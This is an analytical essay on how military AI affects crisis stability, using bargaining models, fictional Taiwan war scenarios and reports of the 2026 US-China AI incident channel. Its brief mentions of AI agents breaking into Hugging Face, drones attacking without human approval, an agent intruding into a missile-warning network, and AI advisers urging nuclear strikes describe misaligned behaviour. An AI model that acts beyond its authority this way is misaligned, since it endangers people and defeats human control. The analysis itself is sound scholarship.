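State A and State B could come close to war over the island before either had decided to fight. Suppose A's fleet has sailed for an exercise near the island and B has put its missile crews on alert. Both governments would still rather settle. Whether they can settle depends partly on how much each would gain by firing first.

### What a first strike is worth

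Fearon's bargaining model covers this case too. Let A's chance of winning be 0.65 if A strikes first and 0.50 if B does. Each side compares a settlement with the war it could start itself, so A will accept no less than 0.65 − cA and B will concede no more than 0.50 + cB. A settlement is possible only if

0.65 − 0.50 ≤ cA + cB.

No settlement holds when striking first improves a side's chance of winning by more than the two sides' combined costs of war. If each side's cost is 0.10, the total of 0.20 exceeds the first-strike gain of 0.15, and A and B can agree on any settlement giving A between 0.55 and 0.60. If A's cost falls to 0.02, the total is only 0.12. A now wants at least 0.63 but B will concede at most 0.60, so any agreement would leave at least one of them better off attacking.

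In this example, a commitment problem arises without anyone misjudging anything. The same kind of problem is behind preventive war, but there it develops over years instead of hours.

Fear can lead to war even when a settlement exists. The table shows what each side can expect when war takes 0.10 from each of them and they have agreed that A should get 0.575.

| | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| Both keep the settlement | 0.575 | 0.425 |
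| It strikes first | 0.55 | 0.40 |
| The other side strikes first | 0.40 | 0.25 |

A and B each prefer the settlement to attacking, but being hit first is much worse than either. Either side does better to strike than to wait if it thinks the other is more than about 14 per cent likely to attack. Suppose B's staff puts the chance of an attack at 10 per cent and advises waiting. A then disperses its aircraft so that a surprise attack could not catch them on the ground. B's staff can't tell this from preparation for an attack and raises its estimate to 20 per cent, so B now does better to strike. A's analysts can foresee this, which gives A reason to strike too, even though it was only protecting its aircraft. Thomas Schelling called this the reciprocal fear of surprise attack.

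A lower cost of war makes such a crisis more likely to turn into war well before it rules out a settlement. If A's cost falls from 0.10 to 0.06, A and B can still settle between 0.59 and 0.60. But each would gain so little from peace that it would strike if it saw just over a 3 per cent chance that the other was about to attack.

Pre-emptive wars have been rare. In 1995 the political scientist Dan Reiter counted only three between states since 1816: the First World War, China's intervention in Korea in 1950 and Israel's attack on Egypt in 1967. A government that attacks first may lose its allies' sympathy and its own public's support, and the figures above don't include those losses. Still, two of the three wars involved great powers, and none of the armies depended on computer networks that an enemy might shut down within minutes.

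### Why the network is an early target

Much of the difference between 0.65 and 0.50 comes from A's own network. A's drones, missiles and headquarters share one picture of the strait, sent through satellites, undersea cables and a few data centres. Without the network, A's thousands of machines can't find their targets. Jacquelyn Schneider, a political scientist at Stanford's Hoover Institution, calls this the capability-vulnerability paradox. The digital systems that make an armed force stronger also give its enemy something worth destroying early. B therefore has a reason to attack the network before A can use it, which gives A a reason to strike first.

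Besides jamming links and bombing data centres, B could poison the data used to train A's models or feed false signals to A's sensors. Protection is difficult because, as the Atlantic Council paper on NATO and AI notes, shielding adds weight and expense to drones whose main attraction is their low price. A state that chose uncrewed forces to make war cheaper may therefore have forces that an enemy can disable at little expense.

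Backup systems reduce the temptation to strike first. Suppose A has a simpler backup network that its crews have practised using, which raises its chance of winning if B strikes first from 0.50 to 0.60. The gain from striking first is then only 0.05. Even with A's cost at 0.02, the two sides can settle between 0.63 and 0.70. B would get worse terms than before, but an agreement could now prevent war. The Atlantic Council paper recommends that NATO keep and rehearse secondary systems for passing on information. Fearon, in Kreps and colleagues, wants American missile forces in the western Pacific to follow the same principles as a secure nuclear second strike, using submarines, bombers and road-mobile launchers. Chinese missiles already threaten American forces there, and he thinks AI could worsen this threat if defenders adapt too slowly.

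Fearon also describes how hacking could discourage an attack. If both sides have probably hacked each other's military systems, neither can be sure that its own will work when needed. When a system fails, commanders may not know whether an enemy or a programming error caused the failure. Fearon suggests that this doubt could be "a mild force for peace" because it makes starting any complex operation riskier.

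He applies the doubt to defence as well as attack, but it restrains A only if it weakens A's plan to attack more than its plan to defend. That is plausible for a landing, in which ships, aircraft and drones must all arrive in the right order, but less plausible for a single missile strike on B's satellites. Doubt could even lead A to act sooner. If its officers suspect that B has planted code that could soon shut down the network, they have a reason to use the network before that happens.

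Fearon also assumes that the two sides are roughly equal at hacking. He notes that a state whose AI could find every intrusion in its own systems while disabling the enemy's would gain a great deal in conventional war, at least for a time, though he does not know whether this is realistic. Such a state would no longer doubt whether its own systems were compromised, while its enemy would still have that doubt.

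### Why small wars can look safe

Suppose A lands on the island. Its cabinet accepts that it could not win a nuclear war, but expects B to reason the same way and keep the fighting small. In the 1960s the political scientist Glenn Snyder described the danger in this reasoning, known as the stability-instability paradox. A more stable nuclear balance makes smaller wars more likely, because leaders who feel sure that nobody will start a nuclear war are less afraid to start a smaller one. The British military writer B. H. Liddell Hart had made a similar point about the hydrogen bomb in 1954.

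James Johnson (2024), in *Revisiting the ‘stability–instability paradox’ in AI-enabled warfare*, distinguishes two versions of the paradox. In the red-line model, fear of nuclear war limits how far the fighting escalates, so a limited war carries almost no nuclear risk. In the brinkmanship model, every limited war between nuclear powers carries some nuclear risk that neither side can remove, and each may deliberately raise that risk to make the other back down. Both models predict more limited wars, but the brinkmanship model does not predict that they will stay limited.

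The choice between these models could decide whether A attacks. In the earlier example of war as an auction, a nuclear war was a hundred times as bad for A as losing the island and fifty times as bad for B. Count the loss of the island as 1 for each side, and suppose that fighting on and around it would mean a loss of 0.02 for A and 0.10 for B. If a limited war has one chance in a thousand of becoming nuclear, that risk adds 0.10 to A's expected loss and 0.05 to B's. The combined loss rises from 0.12 to 0.27, which is above the first-strike gain of 0.15, so a settlement becomes possible again. Leaders who believe the red-line model leave out the extra 0.15 and conclude that war would bring only small losses.

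The historical evidence can't settle which model is right. Johnson cites Bailo and Goldsmith, who warn that research on the paradox relies too heavily on two rivalries, US-Soviet and India-Pakistan. Causation may also run the other way, since states that already fight each other have more reason to build nuclear weapons. India and Pakistan fought at Kargil in 1999, a year after both had tested nuclear bombs, and the war stayed limited. Supporters of the red-line model can cite Kargil as proof that the threat of nuclear war limits escalation, but critics can reply that one lucky outcome is weak evidence of how likely escalation is.

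Johnson argues that AI makes the brinkmanship model more accurate because it leaves leaders less time to think, makes fast operations on land, at sea, in the air and in space harder to follow, and creates new kinds of mistake when people and machines fight together. Better warning systems might help, but he uses the political scientist Robert Jervis's comparison with the game of chicken to explain why the benefit may not last. In the game, two drivers race towards each other and the first to swerve loses. Better brakes would not make it safer, because the drivers would go faster to frighten each other as much as before.

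### Two invented wars over Taiwan

Johnson illustrates this with two fictional wars, both set in 2030. In one, the United States and China have each rushed an AI adviser into service before finishing its tests. At 6:30 one morning, a Taiwanese coastguard boat collides with an uncrewed Chinese vessel and sinks it. False videos and cyberattacks follow. The American system recommends a show of force, and at 7:25 the White House sends an uncrewed bomber over the Taiwan Strait. The Chinese system interprets a rise in American military communications as a sign of attack and advises striking first at bases such as Guam. Chinese leaders agree at 7:50, and five minutes later the American system recommends a limited nuclear response. Millions die, and investigators never fully establish why the systems gave this advice.

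In the other scenario, China has invaded Taiwan. A swarm of Chinese drones loses contact with its controllers and disables an American aircraft carrier without human approval. The United States responds with a conventional strike on the Yulin naval base on Hainan Island, which also houses China's nuclear-armed submarines. American leaders intend a limited response, but Chinese leaders see it as an attempt to destroy their nuclear deterrent. China attacks American bases in Japan and Guam and detonates a nuclear device high above the sea near Hawaii. The electromagnetic pulse disables electronics on nearby ships and aircraft.

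Johnson says that his stories illustrate risks and do not predict events, but he also concludes that they support the brinkmanship model. That conclusion is too strong, because an author can choose to make a fictional war escalate. He acknowledges in a footnote that commanders in the first story could have bought time and avoided the disaster. The plot also depends on leaders on both sides accepting drastic advice within minutes. It draws on the same worry as the simulations in which language models played national leaders.

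The second story depends on a more ordinary mistake. A human commander could target a naval base for good military reasons and overlook what its loss would mean to the enemy. Johnson also cites a 2022 war game by the Center for a New American Security in which human players on each side crossed red lines they did not know the other side had.

### From a coastal radar to nuclear forces

The same thing could happen in the fight for the island. A's targeting software ranks B's assets by how much each one threatens the landing fleet. The highest-ranked assets include a relay satellite, which passes the fleet's position to B's missile crews, and a large radar on B's coast. A disables both in the first hour.

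The satellite also carries orders to B's nuclear launchers, and the radar also scans for nuclear missiles. James Acton of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace calls this mixing of nuclear and conventional systems "entanglement". It is common because separate networks are expensive. Johnson notes evidence that China is using AI and other new technology to improve command systems that serve both its conventional and nuclear forces.

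B's officers now have to guess what A is doing. Suppose they initially thought there was a 10 per cent chance that A was attempting a disarming first strike. They believe such a strike would have a 90 per cent chance of knocking out the satellite, compared with 30 per cent for an ordinary fight for the island. Losing the satellite should therefore raise their estimate to 25 per cent. If the same figures apply to the radar, losing that too should raise it to 50 per cent, even though A has not changed its plans.

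A's generals may find this fear absurd because they know they would be unlikely to destroy all of B's nuclear weapons. But B's staff has to consider what A might believe it could do, and boasts about A's AI would make a disarming strike seem more likely. B therefore sends its mobile nuclear launchers out of their garages. A's software detects the movement and correctly reports it as something B would do before a nuclear launch, but B would also do it to keep the launchers safe. A's ministers must decide whether to leave the launchers alone or attack those they can see, and an attack would confirm B's fear.

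AI could make this sequence more likely in two ways. It finds valuable targets faster, so B may lose several systems within an hour, before its leaders can ask what A intends. And software that measures only the danger to the fleet would rank a satellite as a target without accounting for its other functions. A can put such systems on a list of forbidden targets, as armed forces do with hospitals, but it would then have to leave B's missile crews with a working satellite and accept more losses in the landing. A cabinet that went to war because it expected few losses might find that especially hard to accept.

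### When the first losses are machines

Uncrewed forces may also keep a crisis from growing. Erik Lin-Greenberg, a political scientist at MIT, ran war games in which teams of American national security professionals responded to the loss of either a crewed aircraft or a drone. Teams that lost a drone generally chose milder responses, since they had nobody to rescue or avenge.

This pattern fits the events of June 2019, when Iran shot down a large American surveillance drone. President Trump approved air strikes in response but called them off, saying that killing an estimated 150 people would have been out of proportion to shooting down an unmanned drone. One decision is weak evidence, and he may have had other reasons, but restraint would have been much harder to defend if an American crew had died. The trigger in Johnson's first story is the sinking of an uncrewed vessel. Lin-Greenberg's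 results suggest China might well have ignored that loss.

The absence of a crew can also make governments more willing to send drones into dangerous places, as Lin-Greenberg recognises. Suppose crewed patrols lead to two shootdowns in ten years, each with a 10 per cent chance of starting a wider fight. The chance of at least one such fight is 19 per cent. If uncrewed patrols lead to ten shootdowns over the same period, each with a 2 per cent chance, the overall chance is 18 per cent. The milder responses to drone losses would then barely reduce the overall risk.

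Lin-Greenberg's games also concern the loss of a machine, not an attack by one. If A's drones sink a frigate with 150 sailors aboard and all of them die, B loses 150 people even if A risked none of its own. In the landing, A may accept its own losses calmly while B's public demands revenge. A's cabinet could mistake its own calm for evidence that the fighting is under control.

The Atlantic Council worked with NATO's Office of the Chief Scientist to study responses to an attack by large numbers of AI-enabled drones. At a workshop in Washington, participants considered an imaginary attack in the Baltic region and ranked possible responses by how likely each was to cause escalation. They preferred diplomacy and electronic warfare, such as jamming the drones' signals. Conventional strikes came next, followed by cyber operations and directed-energy weapons such as lasers. They considered a nuclear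 explosion to disable the drones with an electromagnetic pulse highly escalatory and politically unacceptable for NATO.

The Atlantic Council concludes that the use of AI does not by itself make a nuclear response more likely. The likelihood depends on which target an attacker chooses, how much it destroys and how many people it kills. This supports the concern about A's first hour, when A's targets included a satellite and a radar that B's nuclear forces needed.

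The workshop participants' distaste is weak evidence of what an opponent would do. They faced no real danger and were considering NATO's options for defending its own territory. A government losing a war might rank the same responses differently. In Johnson's second story, China uses a nuclear pulse over the sea, where it kills few people directly, and hopes that its enemy will see it as limited. The Atlantic Council describes a similar future, in which rivals come to treat such weapons as a normal response to military AI, as less likely but more dangerous.

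### How smaller wars draw in great powers

Under Premise 5, the rival is a great power, but the first opponent need not be one. Suppose the island belongs to a small non-nuclear country that B has promised to defend. A's cabinet expects an easy win and thinks B will stay out. If B sends ships anyway, A is at war with a nuclear power it did not intend to fight.

Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang (2026) argue in *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* that researchers have concentrated on direct confrontation between great powers and paid too little attention to civil wars, proxy wars and wars involving smaller states. Such wars could lead to a great-power war in three ways. Great powers may support opposite sides and be unable to withdraw, as might happen between India and Pakistan or in Sudan, where Kempkey and colleagues count six outside states involved. Smaller wars may also damage trust between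 great powers, partly by spreading false information. Finally, these wars let armed forces test new AI weapons, which may speed up an arms race.

Their model of the first route multiplies four factors: how often smaller wars occur, how often great powers join on opposite sides, how often that leads to serious escalation, and how often attempts to calm things down fail. They give no numbers for the last three, but invented ones show how the model behaves. They cite a count of 61 conflicts involving at least one state in 2024, the most since records began in 1946. If great powers backed opposite sides in 5 per cent of them, 2 per cent of those escalated seriously each year, and diplomacy failed to stop 10 per cent of those, the result would be

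61 × 0.05 × 0.02 × 0.10 = 0.0061,

or about one great-power war every 164 years. If AI sped up events so much that diplomacy failed 20 per cent of the time instead of 10, the risk would double. A modest drop in diplomats' success rate therefore matters as much as a doubling in the number of wars.

Kempkey and colleagues label this product the probability of a great-power war given a smaller war. But the product already includes the number of smaller wars, so it is closer to the expected number of great-power wars per year. The error does not affect their argument about the direction of the risk, though it would mislead anyone who put real numbers into the formula.

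During the Cold War, the superpowers supported opposite sides in many wars but never fought a major war against each other. Kempkey and colleagues argue that the danger of escalation was always high and that governments managed it, sometimes barely. Leaders could talk to each other, had hours to make decisions, recognised each other's nuclear red lines and could keep some distance from the forces they supported. Kempkey and colleagues expect AI to weaken several of these protections by leaving less time for decisions and making it harder to deny involvement.

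Their Cold War rate of zero is open to question. American and Chinese armies fought each other in Korea from 1950 to 1953, and the Correlates of War project, which compiles widely used data on wars, counts China as a major power from 1950. Soviet pilots also fought American ones, which both governments kept quiet. The Korean War supports the view that smaller wars can draw in great powers. It also shows that great powers can fight each other without using nuclear weapons, although China had none then.

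Kempkey and colleagues mostly make a good case for taking this route seriously, but they don't show how large the risk is. They say that they judged the direction of each change but not its size, and that they did not estimate the risk of a direct great-power war for comparison. They also assume that smaller states and armed groups will obtain capable AI. That assumption matters less for the island, where A's own AI leads it to expect few losses from an attack. If fear of heavy losses deters A from fighting B but not from fighting B's small ally, a war by this indirect route may be more likely than a deliberate attack on B.

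### The US-China channel for AI incidents

The United States and China have begun to build one safeguard for such a crisis, a "communication channel" for AI incidents. The White House announced the plan on 25 September 2026, after a summit in Washington, according to Khaleej Times' *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026). The two countries also began a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI. That summer, hundreds of agents running on OpenAI's models had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

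The direct line between the United States and China was still incomplete in November. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the two countries were establishing it so that either could quickly warn the other of a serious incident, according to Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026). EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reports that, as of 17 November, public statements had not explained who would staff the line or what would happen after an alert. In The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, the investor Stephen Wu asked whether an "incident" would include a stolen model, an intrusion that used AI or a market crash.

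Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day Bessent said they had agreed that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved", according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. China's state news agency gave a less specific account, in which Xi said the two countries should work together to keep AI under human control, according to Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026). Trump also announced "joint guardrails" on AI but gave no details, according to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026). The two leaders expected to meet again in Miami in December.

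The human-involvement rule would make no difference in Johnson's first story, because people approve every attack in it. The rule might matter in the second story, where drones disable a carrier on their own, but only if both governments counted a swarm's attack on one ship as a major operation. A's landing on the island would fully comply with the rule, since A's cabinet orders it.

The channel could help most with accidents before a war. Suppose one of A's experimental AI agents breaks into B's missile-warning network while the two governments are arguing about the island. A could call and say it had not ordered the intrusion, but B would have reason to doubt it, because a government preparing an attack would say the same. A could make its claim more believable by revealing how the agent got in, handing over the records of what it did and helping B remove it, since an attacker would not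 want to give up such a useful way in. Doing so would also expose A's methods. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, the China specialist Paul Triolo said the channel's durability would depend on how well it protected sensitive information.

Triolo also points out that each government would first need a domestic system that required companies to report serious incidents. Otherwise A's officials might learn about the agent from B. He expects technical staff to run the channel, while Melanie Sisson of the Brookings Institution says that an incident affecting nuclear command systems should quickly reach both leaders. Passing a warning upwards takes time, and in Johnson's first story only 30 minutes pass between the bomber's flight and the recommendation to use nuclear weapons.

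A hotline also helps only if the other side answers. After an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023, the Pentagon said that China's defence minister had declined a call from his American counterpart. China may have wanted to show anger, or to avoid making the United States feel safer about conducting surveillance near China's coast. B might refuse A's calls during a landing for similar reasons, or because its leaders suspected A only wanted to delay their response.

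The dialogue could do more if A and B used it before a crisis to agree not to attack satellites and radars that serve nuclear forces. Neither would then expect to lose one in a small war. But each would first have to tell the other which systems those were, which would give the other a list of what to destroy in a larger war. B would also be tempted to connect its anti-ship missiles to a protected satellite. If B did so, A would have to choose between breaking the agreement and leaving its fleet exposed.
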